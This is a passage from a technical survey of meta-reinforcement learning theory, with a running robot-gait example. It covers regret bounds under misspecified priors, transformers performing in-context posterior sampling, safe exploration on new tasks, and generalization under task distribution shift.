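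The proof uses a hybrid distribution that combines the histories that occur under the true prior with the beliefs of the learner that has the wrong prior. The expected distance between the posteriors equals the distance from the true distribution to this hybrid. By the triangle inequality, that is at most the distance from the true distribution to the wrong prior's own distribution, plus the distance from the wrong prior's distribution to the hybrid. Each of these two distances is at most TV(P, P′), which gives the factor of two.

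Thompson sampling chooses its action by drawing from the posterior, so the two learners' action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do. If both learners use the same random draws as far as possible, they take different actions at any given step with probability at most 2·TV(P, P′). Over H steps, the probability that their histories diverge is at most 2H·TV(P, P′). The proof then uses the worst case for any divergence, a loss of B on each of the H steps. Multiplying this total loss by the probability of divergence gives the bound. It is quadratic in H because the histories can diverge at any of the H steps and the learner may lose reward on all of them.

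### How the worst case arises

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the rate cannot be improved in general. When the horizon is long, there are many more actions than steps, and the distance is much smaller than 1/H, some pairs of priors produce a loss of nearly

H² · TV(P, P′)/2

for mean rewards between 0 and 1. This is a quarter of the upper bound.

A simple example reaches this rate. Suppose a robot has 10,000 gaits, and on almost every floor exactly one of them works and earns 1 per step. A small test step earns almost nothing but reveals which gait works. On one floor in 1,000, no gait works and the test step earns 1. A learner with the correct prior draws one of these rare floors, and so takes the test step, in about 10% of 100-step tasks. From then on it uses the right gait. A learner whose prior leaves out the rare floors never takes the test step and keeps trying gaits at random.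 On average it earns about 5 less per task than the first learner, and the upper bound on this loss is 20.

The loss is this large because one lucky action reveals which gait works, and there are too many gaits to find the right one by trial. With only two gaits, the robot can find the one that works by trying both.

In a long task, the learner can recover from a poor prior. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the prior then needs only a "grain of truth", a small positive probability for the real task. In the stride example, every slip on a long stride multiplies the odds of oil by eight, so even a prior probability of one in a million rises above 50% after seven slips in a row. The robot's loss then levels off, while the bound keeps growing with H². The robot still learns about the oil by slipping on it, and if the prior probability of oil is exactly zero, no number of slips will raise that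 probability.

### Which algorithms the theorem covers

The theorem extends to algorithms whose actions change gradually with their beliefs. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm n-Monte Carlo if, for any history, the total variation distance between its action probabilities under two priors is at most n times the distance between the posteriors. The bound then becomes

2nH² · TV(P, P′) · B.

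Thompson sampling has n = 1. A version that draws k possible tasks and takes the action with the highest value in any of them has n = k. Methods that look ahead have a larger n. For a two-step method that takes k₁ samples for the current step and k₂ for the next, n is the number of actions times k₁(2k₂ + 3). In the example with 20 actions, Simchowitz and colleagues used ten samples of each kind, so n is 4,600. The look-ahead method did much better than Thompson sampling, but with ten steps per task, its bound is informative only if the priors are less than about 1/92,000 apart.

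An algorithm that always takes a certain action if there is any chance of its being best is not n-Monte Carlo for any n. The same is true of a safety rule with a sharp threshold. If the robot refuses to take long strides when the probability of oil exceeds 1%, priors of 0.9% and 1.1% lead to opposite actions even though they are only 0.002 apart, and the gap could be smaller still. The theorem therefore does not cover Thompson sampling with such a rule added.

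### Estimating the prior from earlier tasks

To use the bound, the meta-learner has to estimate the prior closely in total variation distance. Simchowitz and colleagues do this by exploring in the first T tasks, fitting the prior's parameters to the results and then using the fitted prior. When each action either succeeds or fails, and its success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1), the number of tasks needed for an error of ε is of order

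A² ln(A/δ)/ε²,

where A is the number of actions and δ the permitted probability of failure.

The learner must try the same action at least twice within a task. One attempt per floor can't distinguish a gait that works half the time on every floor from one that always works on half of the floors and never on the rest, because both succeed 50% of the time. With two attempts per floor, the results always agree for the second gait but only half the time for the first.

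Doubling the horizon while keeping the same bound on total loss requires cutting the error to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many tasks. For Gaussian priors in which the actions' rewards may be correlated, the number of tasks grows as A⁴, where A is the number of actions. With six actions and an error of 0.01, it is about 13 million times an unspecified constant. In the paper's simulation with six actions, 5,000 exploration tasks were enough to come close to the performance of the true prior, so ordinary cases may need far fewer tasks than the bound requires. The bound on the loss from a wrong prior also holds, almost unchanged, in decision problems where the agent sees only part of the state, but the prior may be much harder to estimate there.

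### Choosing an action after a trial period

Sometimes only the final choice matters, as when a company tests several web page designs and then keeps one. Simple regret is the gap in mean reward between the best action and the one the learner selects at the end of the trial. Azizi, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization*, have the learner select an action at random in proportion to how often it tried each one. Expected simple regret then equals expected total regret divided by H, and the cost of a wrong prior is at most

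2H · TV(P, P′) · B.

With H = 10, B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 1. The bound gets worse as the trial gets longer, and Azizi and colleagues prove that this can really happen when the number of actions grows with the trial.

They also compare two meta-learners. The first fits a single prior to past tasks. If the error in that prior shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks, the meta-learner's simple regret per task is of order H/√T + 1/√H. For H = 100, the regret from learning the prior (the first term) takes about a million tasks to fall to the level of the second term. The second meta-learner keeps a distribution over possible priors, which reduces the first term to about 1/√(HT). But it requires advance knowledge of which priors are likely, and its updates are easy to compute only in special cases, such as Gaussian ones.

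Simple regret does not count performance during the trial, which is the most dangerous period for a robot. A robot that falls throughout the trial and then settles on the best gait has zero simple regret.

### Tasks in which actions change the state

In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025) extend Thompson sampling with learned priors to finite-horizon decision processes. Unlike in the problems so far, actions in these processes affect which state the agent faces next. Each task has K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. The prior describes optimal action values, which are the expected total rewards from taking a given action and then acting optimally. Zhou and colleagues assume that these values are weighted sums of known features, and that each task's weights are drawn from one Gaussian distribution shared by all tasks.

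Their algorithm starts with a vague prior. Once it has seen enough tasks, it estimates the weights of each past task by regression and uses their average as the prior mean. Its meta-regret is the reward it loses relative to an oracle, which runs the same kind of Thompson sampling with the true prior. If the algorithm knows the covariance of the weights and T is larger than about H², the total meta-regret over T tasks is at most of order

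H⁴S^(3/2)√(AKT),

up to logarithms. The average per task therefore falls like 1/√T. If it has to learn the covariance too, K becomes K³ in this formula and the required number of tasks rises to about H²K². For H = 5 and K = 200, this is a million tasks instead of 25, although in a simulation of that size the algorithm matched the oracle within 100 tasks.

Learning the covariance is risky because an estimate that is too small makes the learner overconfident. Suppose the learner estimates a prior variance of 0.01 for some parameter, and each observation has a noise variance of 1. After ten observations, the prior mean has 91% of the weight in the posterior mean, so a wrong prior mean would outweigh the data. Zhou and colleagues counter this with prior widening, which adds a constant to the estimated variance in every direction. If the constant is 1, as in their simulation, the prior mean's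 weight drops to 9%.

The theorems show that the learner approaches the oracle, but not that the learned prior reduces total regret. The oracle's own regret bound is of order H³S^(3/2)√(AK) per task, the same as for an algorithm that has no learned prior and treats every task as new. The detailed proof of the oracle's bound covers only a simpler case, in which every state and action has its own weight and the weights are independent under the prior.

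Another assumption looks too strong as printed. The algorithm begins each task by collecting enough data to estimate all the weights. The proof that this phase is short requires the features of each state-action pair, on their own, to be informative in all directions. One observation can't determine two unknown weights, so this condition can hold only with a single feature. A workable version would presumably require the early episodes, taken together, to cover all the features.

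### Transformers that imitate posterior sampling

Computing an exact posterior is impractical for most neural-network models. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, avoid this problem by learning a network's features in advance. On a new task, only the noise level and the linear weights on those features are unknown, and the exact posterior for both is easy to compute. Another approach trains a network to behave as if it sampled from the posterior, without computing one.

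Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They collect a record of interactions for each of many training tasks and train the transformer to predict the best action in a given state from that record. On a new task, the record starts empty. The transformer outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities and adds the result to the record. The network's weights stay fixed, so all adaptation comes from the growing record, or context.

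The best prediction is the posterior probability that each action is optimal. In the stride example, among training floors whose record shows one slip on a long stride, 47% are oily, and the short stride is best on those. A well-trained network therefore gives the short stride a probability of 0.47. Drawing an action from these probabilities is equivalent to drawing a floor from the posterior and taking its best stride. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses the same interpretation and adds that the implicit posterior concentrates on the true task as the context grows. This requires pretraining to have given the true task nonzero probability.

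Lee and colleagues prove that the transformer is equivalent to posterior sampling under three conditions:

- The network matches the pretraining distribution exactly, for every state and every record.
- The actions in the training records depend only on what the data-collecting agent had observed. If an engineer who knew the floor chose the strides, a short stride would itself be evidence of oil. After deployment, the network could then mistake its own random choice of a short stride for such evidence.
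- In tasks with several steps per episode, the network also receives the states and actions from earlier in the episode. Otherwise it might start an episode with the best plan for one possible task and finish it with the plan for another. The version that Lee and colleagues use in their experiments leaves this out as an approximation.

Their regret bound also requires pretraining to cover the test tasks. If no task is more than C times as likely at test time as in pretraining, the expected regret over K episodes is at most of order

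C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK),

up to logarithms. The factor C appears because regret is never negative, so making a task up to C times as common can raise its contribution to the average by at most that factor. If oily floors make up 1% of pretraining and 50% of deployment, C is at least 50. If they never appear in pretraining, C is infinite. This was formally the case in one of Lee and colleagues' own experiments, where the transformer found its way to goals that they had held out of pretraining.

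Even with perfect coverage, the bound becomes informative only after many episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, it falls below the largest possible regret after about 800,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With C = 50, this takes 2 billion episodes.

When actions do not affect the state, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies, because the transformer is equivalent to Thompson sampling. Suppose one deployment floor in 1,000 is of a type that never appeared in pretraining, and the pretraining and deployment distributions otherwise match. C is infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.001. Over ten steps with B = 1, the transformer loses at most 0.2 on average relative to one pretrained on the right mixture, though it could lose as much as 10 on the new type of floor.

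### Pretraining with limited data

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace the assumption of an exact fit with an error that depends on the amount of training data. A transformer learns from T training tasks of m steps each to imitate an expert, which may be an existing learning algorithm or a source of optimal actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total reward on new tasks from the same distribution differs from that of the algorithm it is meant to imitate by at most a constant times

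m²√R · ( √(ln(Nm/δ)/T) + √ε ).

Here N is a covering number that counts reference transformers instead of reference tasks, and ε measures how closely the best of these transformers can match the target. The factor m² arises for much the same reason as H² in the earlier bound, since the transformer can make a mistake on any of m steps and each mistake may affect all the later ones.

R measures how well the training records cover the actions that the target algorithm would take. It is 1 if the target collected the records, but then the transformer only learns to match that algorithm. With optimal actions as labels, the target is Thompson sampling, and R can be very large. For example, if the training records come from a robot that picks between two gaits by tossing a coin, while the target algorithm takes one of them 90% of the time, each step multiplies R by 1.64. After 20 steps R is about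 20,000, and the number of training tasks must grow by the same factor. But Lee and colleagues show that with an exact fit, the choice of algorithm that collected the records makes no difference, as long as the records cover the same possibilities and the algorithm had no hidden knowledge of the task.

Lin and colleagues also construct transformers that closely imitate Thompson sampling and other standard algorithms. When rewards are linear in d features, the regret is then of order d√m plus the imitation error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the imitation error is the smaller term only when T exceeds about RA³m^4.75. For two actions and 100 steps, this is about 25 billion training tasks even if R = 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the parameters with the highest likelihood, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

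*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound for environments that change while the agent is learning. It makes no assumption about how the training environments change, but it requires a large enough model and dataset, and it assumes that the transformer can learn to approximate an expert's action probabilities.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work that trains such networks by minimizing regret directly instead of by imitation. For a transformer with a single simplified layer, the parameters that minimize this loss implement follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard online-learning algorithm whose regret bound does not depend on a prior. That result covers only this small network, and only if training reaches the minimum.

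## Proofs of safety at every step on a new task

In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Khattar, Ding and colleagues proved bounds on constraint violation averaged over tasks. These bounds can hold even if a robot breaks its limits badly on one floor. Safe exploration is stricter because it requires every policy the robot runs on the new floor to be safe. The main proofs cover methods that start from a policy already safe on every task the robot may meet and change it in small, controlled steps. The proofs differ in how much the robot must know about the new floor.

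### Adapting with a single formula

*Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) defines each constraint as a limit on expected total cost. Its meta-learner searches for a meta-policy that stays within the limits on every task and yields as much reward as possible after one adaptation step. On a new task, the agent can repeat that step any number of times.

The step relies on advantages. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the extra total reward the robot gets if it takes action a in state s and then returns to its current policy, compared with following that policy throughout. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. With one constraint, the adapted policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

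exp( f(s, a) + [A(s, a) − u·A_c(s, a)]/η ).

Here f is the current policy's score for the action, so the policy would not change without the second term. The number u is the weight on cost. The step gets smaller as η = λ + (1 − γ)uλ_c gets larger, where γ is the discount factor and λ and λ_c are fixed penalties for moving away from the current policy.

Suppose the current policy chooses long and short strides equally often. The reward and cost advantages are both 1 for a long stride and −1 for a short one. Let γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and λ_c = 5. If the weight on cost, u, is 0, the adapted policy takes long strides 88% of the time. If u = 2, it takes them 27% of the time. A standard optimization method finds the value of u at which the policy meets its limit.

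Xu and Zhu prove that if the current policy is safe and the penalties are large enough, the adapted policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The robot can always keep its current policy, so the best available choice is never worse. The penalties matter because the advantages describe the current policy and become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it. Each adapted policy is a safe starting point for the next step, so the whole sequence is safe.

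How close the result comes to the optimum depends on how much safety the designer wants. Let

B = 4γαA_max·R/(1 − γ)²,

where α is a constant, A_max is the largest cost advantage and R measures how widely the tasks differ. The designer chooses a reserve ε between 0 and B. On every task, the adapted policy exceeds its cost limit by at most B − ε. The theorem compares its average reward with that of the best policies that stay at least ε below the limit, less a term that grows with the variation between tasks. If ε = B, the adapted policy never exceeds the limit, but the comparator is a cautious policy that may earn much less than the optimum. If ε = 0, the comparator is the true optimum, but the violation can be as large as B.

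For γ = 0.9, B is 360·αA_max·R. If αA_max is 1 and the cost limit is 2, R must be no larger than about 0.0056. If R is larger, no policy can keep its cost at least B below the limit, because costs can't be negative, and there is no policy to compare the strictly safe version with.

### What the robot must know about the floor

The formula contains the advantages on the new floor, which a newly arrived robot does not know. Ni and Kamgarpour object that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes a known test task. The robot could safely estimate the advantages by running the meta-policy, but a step that looks safe under the estimates may actually be unsafe.

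Accurate estimates can take a lot of data. If a policy's total cost per walk lies between 0 and 10, estimating its average to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 walks under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). The formula needs an estimate for every state and action, including actions that the meta-policy rarely takes. Li and colleagues left Xu and Zhu's method and two related ones out of their comparison because they could not get satisfactory performance from them with the amount of interaction allowed, and they suggest that the methods may need too many samples.

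### Floors that follow a pattern

The order of the tasks can help predict the next one. In a building where 10% of floors are oily, an oily floor may have an 80% chance of being followed by another, because the same leak reaches both. Such a sequence is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next task depend only on the current one. *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2025) treats the choice of initialization as a separate reinforcement learning problem, where the state is the current task and the action is the choice of meta-parameters for the next task. Such a meta-learner could start more cautiously after an oily floor than after a dry one.

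Yuan and colleagues place a mask over the policy that reduces the probability of unsafe actions to "a sufficiently small value". How small it must be depends on how long the robot operates. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one unsafe action over 10,000 steps is 63%. If the chance per step is one in a million, it falls to 1%. The mask also requires information about which actions are unsafe on the new floor, and the order of the tasks gives only probabilities for this.

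### Collecting and eliminating policies

Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the task is known. Their algorithm extends an earlier one for problems without constraints, from *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022). Ye and colleagues first show that the robot generally has to adapt, because the best action on one task may be the worst on another, and then no single policy is close to optimal on both.

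During training, the Policy Collection-Elimination algorithm collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every task. On the new task, it tries the most promising policy and discards it if the rewards fall short of the prediction. Over K episodes, regret is of order √(CK), where C measures the complexity of the task distribution. Learning from scratch gives √(SAHK) for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and C = 80, prior training cuts the bound to a tenth.

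But Ye and colleagues also prove that for some families of tasks, even exact knowledge of the distribution reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 once K is large enough. A robot that spends long enough on one floor learns about it directly, so what it knew about other floors matters less.

Policy Collection-Elimination is unsafe under constraints because it runs each candidate policy directly, and the best gait for one floor may cause falls on another. Ni and Kamgarpour show that a check on the constraint score limits the total violation to order √(CK), plus a term proportional to K. To rule out violations during the search, they need a policy that is safe on all tasks.

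### Training: reference tasks and one safe policy

Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

1. Draw N tasks from the training distribution.
2. Pick the task that has the most others within a distance ε, set all of those aside, and repeat until at most a share 3δ of the tasks remains. The picked tasks are the reference tasks.
3. If there are n reference tasks, check that √(n ln(2N/δ)/(N − n)) is no larger than δ. If it is larger, double N and start again.
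4. For each reference task, compute a near-optimal policy and record its expected reward and constraint score. These policies are the candidates.
5. Compute one policy that is safe with margin ξ on all the reference tasks, and record its results on each.

Xu and Zhu's training method can carry out the last step. It repeatedly improves the policy on whichever task it currently violates most.

The reference tasks can stand in for a new one because small differences between tasks have limited effects. If two tasks are at most ε apart, the expected reward or constraint score of any policy differs between them by at most εL, where

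L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)².

The squared term arises for much the same reason as H² in the bounds for learned priors. For γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, L is 190.

The theorem requires (8L + 18)ε ≤ ξ. With L = 190, ε can be at most ξ/1538, or about 0.00065 when ξ = 1. The safe policy then keeps at least 88% of its margin on a new task near a reference task. But two floors where a foot slips with probabilities of 5.0% and 5.1% are too far apart to count as neighbours.

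The printed formula for L leaves out differences in where episodes start. If the starting conditions can also differ by ε, the same argument gives 210 instead of 190, and ε can be at most ξ/1698.

### Testing: a mixture that shifts towards the candidate

On the new floor, the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward. Before each episode, it chooses that candidate with probability w and the safe policy otherwise, then runs the chosen policy for the whole episode. The weight w starts at 0.

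The algorithm keeps comparing the average reward and constraint score with the predictions from training. After n episodes at the same weight, it rejects the candidate if either average is off by at least

√(2 ln(4K/δ)/(n(1 − γ)²)) + ε(L + 1),

where K is the planned number of episodes. The first term allows for chance and the second for the difference between the new floor and its nearest reference task. After a rejection, the algorithm returns to w = 0 and takes the next most promising candidate.

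The candidate from the nearest reference task performs roughly as predicted, so the algorithm is unlikely to reject it. The algorithm may also keep a candidate from a different reference task, but only if that candidate performs about as well as predicted. Keeping it loses little reward, because the algorithm chose it for having the highest predicted reward.

If the candidate passes for long enough, the algorithm raises w. The safety proof relies on the mixture's expected constraint score changing linearly with w. Suppose the safe policy scores 1 and a mixture with w = 10% scores 0.8. The score falls by 0.2 for every ten percentage points, so the mixture stays feasible up to w = 50%, where the score reaches 0. The algorithm has only estimates of these scores, so it raises w by less than this calculation would allow. The proof is by induction, starting from the safe policy, which is feasible.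 At each stage, the algorithm uses the data to confirm that the current mixture has enough margin for the next increase.

This is slow with the proof's constants. Take γ = 0.9, ξ = 1, ε = 0.00065, δ = 0.001 and K = 10 million, with a safe policy that scores 1 and a candidate whose predicted score is 0. The algorithm runs only the safe policy for the first 78,000 episodes. The candidate then gets a weight of 3.6%, which rises to 16% after ten more increases and 37% after twenty. It levels off at 50% after about 40 increases and eight million episodes. For the weight to reach 95%, ε would have to be ten times smaller. (The formula for this rate lacks a factor ε in the main text of the paper but has it in the appendix.)

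### What "safe" means here

In a summary for general readers, Ni and Kamgarpour describe their method as "maintaining safety at every step". The theorem guarantees safety for the mixture, which includes the coin toss, but the candidate that the robot runs after the toss may be unsafe.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and constraint scores between −1 and 1 per step, the worst possible total constraint score at γ = 0.9 is −10, which a candidate gets if it breaks the limit at every step. At a weight of 3.6%, the robot would run this candidate in about one episode in 28, and the good scores from the other 27 would offset it. The algorithm sets the first weight as high as it can while a cautious estimate of the safe policy's score still offsets the worst possible candidate. If the candidate earned its predicted reward, the robot could run it roughly 3,000 times at this weight, and all of those episodes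 would count as safe exploration under the theorem.

This matters little if a violation causes slightly too much wear on a motor, but if it causes a fall that destroys the robot, the guarantee is much weaker than the phrase "safe exploration" suggests.

Li and colleagues instead use the probability that the robot never enters an unsafe state, and they prove that the highest achievable probability satisfies a recursive equation. This probability is 0 if the robot is unsafe now. Otherwise, it equals its average over the next states and beliefs when the robot takes the action that makes this average highest. If the robot's proposed action has too low a probability of staying safe, a filter replaces it with the safest action.

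To make the equation easier to solve, Li and colleagues assume that the episode may end at random after each step. This assumption can make a policy look safer than it is. If an episode ends with probability 1% after each step, a policy with a 0.1% chance of violation per step gets a safety value of 0.91, although it would be certain to fail eventually if the episode never ended. The value approaches the true one as the chance of ending goes to zero. The implemented version also replaces the exact beliefs and safety values with neural networks, and the proofs do not bound the errors of those networks.

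### Why a policy safe on every task must exist

When the robot starts its first episode, the only information available about the floor is the distribution it came from. The robot's first policy must therefore be safe on nearly every floor it might be on. Any algorithm that guarantees safety from the first episode needs such a policy, whether or not its designers state this as an assumption.

The assumption fails if different floors require opposite behaviour. Suppose some corridors have a hole on the left and others have one on the right, and the robot can't see the hole. Each corridor has a safe route, but no single route is safe in all of them. A camera could solve the problem, because a policy can respond to what the robot observes. Ni and Kamgarpour's example is a driving policy that avoids collisions in every task. For a wheeled robot, standing still may be enough, but a drone in flight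 doesn't have that option.

The safety margin allows the robot to experiment. If the safe policy only just met the constraint, the first weight would be zero and the robot could never try anything else. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the margin exists on all tasks, but training can verify it only on the reference tasks. The bound εL extends the margin to nearby tasks, but a floor outside the training distribution may not be near any reference task.

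### The regret bound and its linear term

Over K episodes, Ni and Kamgarpour bound the regret on the new task, up to constants and logarithms, by

√(CK)/((1 − γ)²ξ) + εK/(ξ(1 − γ)³).

Here C is the covering number at distance ε. The bound depends on C and K in the same way as the bound of Ye and colleagues. The margin ξ is new, and halving it doubles the bound.

For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the average regret per episode is of order 100√(C/K) + 1000ε and cannot exceed 10. With C = 1,000, the first term falls below 10 after 100,000 episodes and reaches 0.1 after a billion.

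The second term does not fall at all, since it represents regret that grows in proportion to K. The candidates are only near-optimal for the new task, finite episodes give slightly wrong estimates, and the safe policy never loses its weight completely. At ε = 0.00065 this term is 0.65 per episode before constants, and the constants are large. The proof allows the chosen candidate's predicted reward to fall short of the optimum by

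4εL(1 + 1/(ξ(1 − γ))),

which is 5.4 out of a possible 10. Reducing this gap to 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.000012. A value of ε that is small enough for safety can therefore be far too large for good performance.

A smaller ε increases the covering number, especially if several properties of the floor vary. Suppose each property follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.03, scaled so that changing a property by 0.01 moves the task a distance of 0.01. At ε = 0.00065, Ni and Kamgarpour's formula gives a covering number on the order of 150 for one property, 29,000 for two and 6 million for three.

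### What no safe learner can improve on

The same analysis gives the number of samples the robot needs from the new task. To end up with a feasible policy whose reward is within about κ of the optimum, it needs on the order of

C/(ξ²κ²(1 − γ)⁵)

samples, where C now counts reference tasks at the much smaller distance ξκ(1 − γ)³. For γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and κ = 0.1, this is 10 million times C, and the distance is 0.0001.

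The best previous method that Ni and Kamgarpour cite explores safely and learns a model of the task from scratch, using on the order of S²A/(ξ²κ²(1 − γ)⁶) samples. With 100 states and 4 actions, prior training therefore helps if C is below about 400,000. If one property varies evenly over a range of length 1, C is on the order of 10,000 and training helps a great deal. If two properties vary this way, C is on the order of 100 million and, according to the bounds, the robot would do better learning from scratch.

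Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. They construct a family of tasks in which a branching path leads to many doors. Behind each door, one action keeps the agent where it is with some probability. The tasks differ only in which door has a slightly higher probability, and the difference shrinks with κ and ξ. To find the right door, the agent must test all of them, and each test takes order 1/(ξ²κ²(1 − γ)⁵) samples. The total matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

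This lower bound applies even to an agent that can try any action in any state and may break the constraints while it learns, as long as its final policy is feasible. So once training has supplied a safe policy, exploring safely does not increase the order of the number of samples needed in the worst case.

The result concerns one deliberately difficult family, so other families may need far fewer samples. The proof also requires fewer than 1/δ tasks, because with δ = 0.001 and 1,000 equally likely doors, for example, an agent could ignore one door and still succeed with the required probability.

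### What the constants require

The theorem's confidence level, 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, is about 91% when δ = 0.001 and the covering number C is, for illustration, 1,000.

The number of training tasks is of order C/δ², which is 10⁹ before logarithmic factors. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, the formula is

4C ln²(C/δ)/δ²,

or about 760 billion tasks. The algorithm may stop earlier. It begins with 48 million tasks and keeps doubling the number, and if 1,000 reference tasks are enough, it first meets its stopping rule at about 49 billion. But it also compares every pair of tasks, which would then take about 10²¹ comparisons. Raising the confidence from 91% to 99%, with the same covering number, requires a δ of about 0.00011 and nearly 80 times as many training tasks.

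A longer horizon makes the conditions even stricter. Setting γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions per second. L is then 19,900, and ε can be at most about 0.000006 when ξ = 1.

These figures are sufficient conditions from a proof, not measurements of what is needed. Ni and Kamgarpour ran their own experiment on a laptop, using tasks that differed only in the level of random noise. Two tasks could therefore be compared by their noise levels alone, and a policy that was safe at the highest level was safe at all of them. A designer may well get good results from a few thousand training tasks, but the 91% applies only if training meets the theorem's conditions. A designer who stops earlier can still use the algorithm but cannot cite this theorem as evidence that it is safe.

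## What the proofs say when the new task differs from the training tasks

Most of the guarantees for a new task assume that it comes from the training distribution, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave other cases to future work. But a robot's next building may have a different mix of floors from the simulator, or floors that the simulator never produced. Some proofs cover such changes, and their guarantees depend on how the difference is measured.

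### Two kinds of distance

Suppose the training floors have friction coefficients spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.2. A floor with friction 0.399 is almost the same as some of the training floors, so the distance between these tasks is small. But if every floor in a building has friction 0.399, the total variation distance between that building's distribution and the training distribution is 1, the maximum, because the two distributions have no tasks in common.

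The reverse also happens. In the earlier example, one deployment floor in 1,000 was of a new type, so the two distributions were only 0.001 apart, but the new floors could be unlike anything the robot had practised on.

A bound based on the distance between task distributions limits how often the policy does badly over many floors. A guarantee for the particular floor the robot is on requires a distance between individual tasks.

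### An unseen task with similar data

*Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) proves a bound for a single unseen task. The paper studies MAML, which looks for an initialization from which one or a few gradient steps give a low loss. Each task is a supervised learning problem with its own data distribution, and the learner adapts by taking one gradient step on a few labelled examples.

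Let p be the data distribution of the new task, p₁ to p_T those of the training tasks, and p̄ the equal mixture of the training distributions. For any initialization, the expected loss after adaptation differs between the new task and the training average by at most

D = 4αG² · (average of TV(p, pₜ)) + (M + 2αG²) · TV(p, p̄),

where α is the step size, G the length of the largest gradient and M the largest loss. If the meta-learner comes within ε of the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, its expected excess loss on the new task is at most

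ε + 2D.

One D accounts for the change in the learner's loss between the training tasks and the new task, and the other accounts for the same change in the comparator's loss. The comparator starts from the best initialization for the new task and takes the same single gradient step, but it may itself perform poorly.

Suppose losses and gradients are at most 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the new task's data distribution is at distance 0.1 from that of every training task, D is at most 0.16, which adds at most 0.32 to the excess loss. At a distance of 0.31, this limit reaches 1 and the bound is useless.

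More data from the same training tasks does not reduce this addition. Fallah and colleagues show that with T tasks and m examples per task, ε shrinks like 1/(Tm), but D stays the same. More varied training tasks can reduce it. Suppose the tasks differ only in how often a foot slips, and the new task has a slip rate of 27.5%. If every training task has a slip rate of 5%, 2D is 0.72. If half have a rate of 5% and half 50%, the mixture matches the new task exactly and 2D falls to 0.18. A designer who expects the new task to resemble certain training tasks can also give those tasks more weight.

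The proof avoids a bound that grows with k, the number of examples used for adaptation. Comparing two batches of k examples directly could give a distance up to k times the distance between single examples. Fallah and colleagues instead pair the examples from the two tasks so that the two examples in each pair are identical as often as possible. Each pair then differs with probability TV(p, pₜ) and affects only 1/k of the average gradient, so the factor k cancels.

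The theorem assumes losses that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere. Convexity matters mainly for ε. The comparison between tasks uses little more than the limits on the loss and its gradient, so something like the distance term probably holds for neural networks too. A more serious obstacle is again that a robot's gait affects the data it receives next, an effect that supervised learning leaves out.

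### Tasks that vary among themselves

Even without a shift, a new task can differ a lot from the training tasks because the distribution itself is broad. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, study the gap between the expected loss on a new task and the loss measured in training. The usual analysis averages this gap over tasks, so a pleasant surprise on one task can cancel an unpleasant one on another. Jose and Simeone average its absolute size instead. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that the average is at most

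√((I + ε)/2) + B.

The term I measures how much the meta-learner's output depends on the data from any one training task, and B covers the error from having limited data on the new task. The remaining quantity, ε, is the average KL divergence between the data sets of two randomly chosen tasks. More training tasks reduce I but not ε, so the bound doesn't approach zero. Jose and Simeone regard this as correct, because no one can determine the exact loss on an unseen task from training losses.

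The bound can get weaker as the amount of data per task grows, even though more data would normally help the learner. In one example, the learner estimates the mean of noisy observations, and ε is the number of observations per task times the ratio of the variance between tasks to the variance of the noise. If this ratio is 0.01, the ε part of the bound rises from 0.22 with ten observations to 1 with 200. This happens because larger data sets make any two tasks easier to tell apart, which increases the KL divergence.

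Because KL divergence can be infinite, Jose and Simeone give a second bound that uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. If a foot never slips on one floor and slips half the time on another, the Jensen-Shannon divergence for a single step is 0.22. For losses between 0 and 1, the second bound is still useless once the average divergence passes 0.5, because it then exceeds 1.

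Averaging absolute gaps gives some protection against bad individual tasks. If the average is at most 0.05, then at most 10% of draws of the training and test tasks can have a gap above 0.5, because more such draws would by themselves push the average above 0.05. In a regression experiment with four training tasks, Jose and Simeone found that the absolute gap grew as the tasks became more varied, while the usual measure hardly changed.

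### Training for the worst mixture

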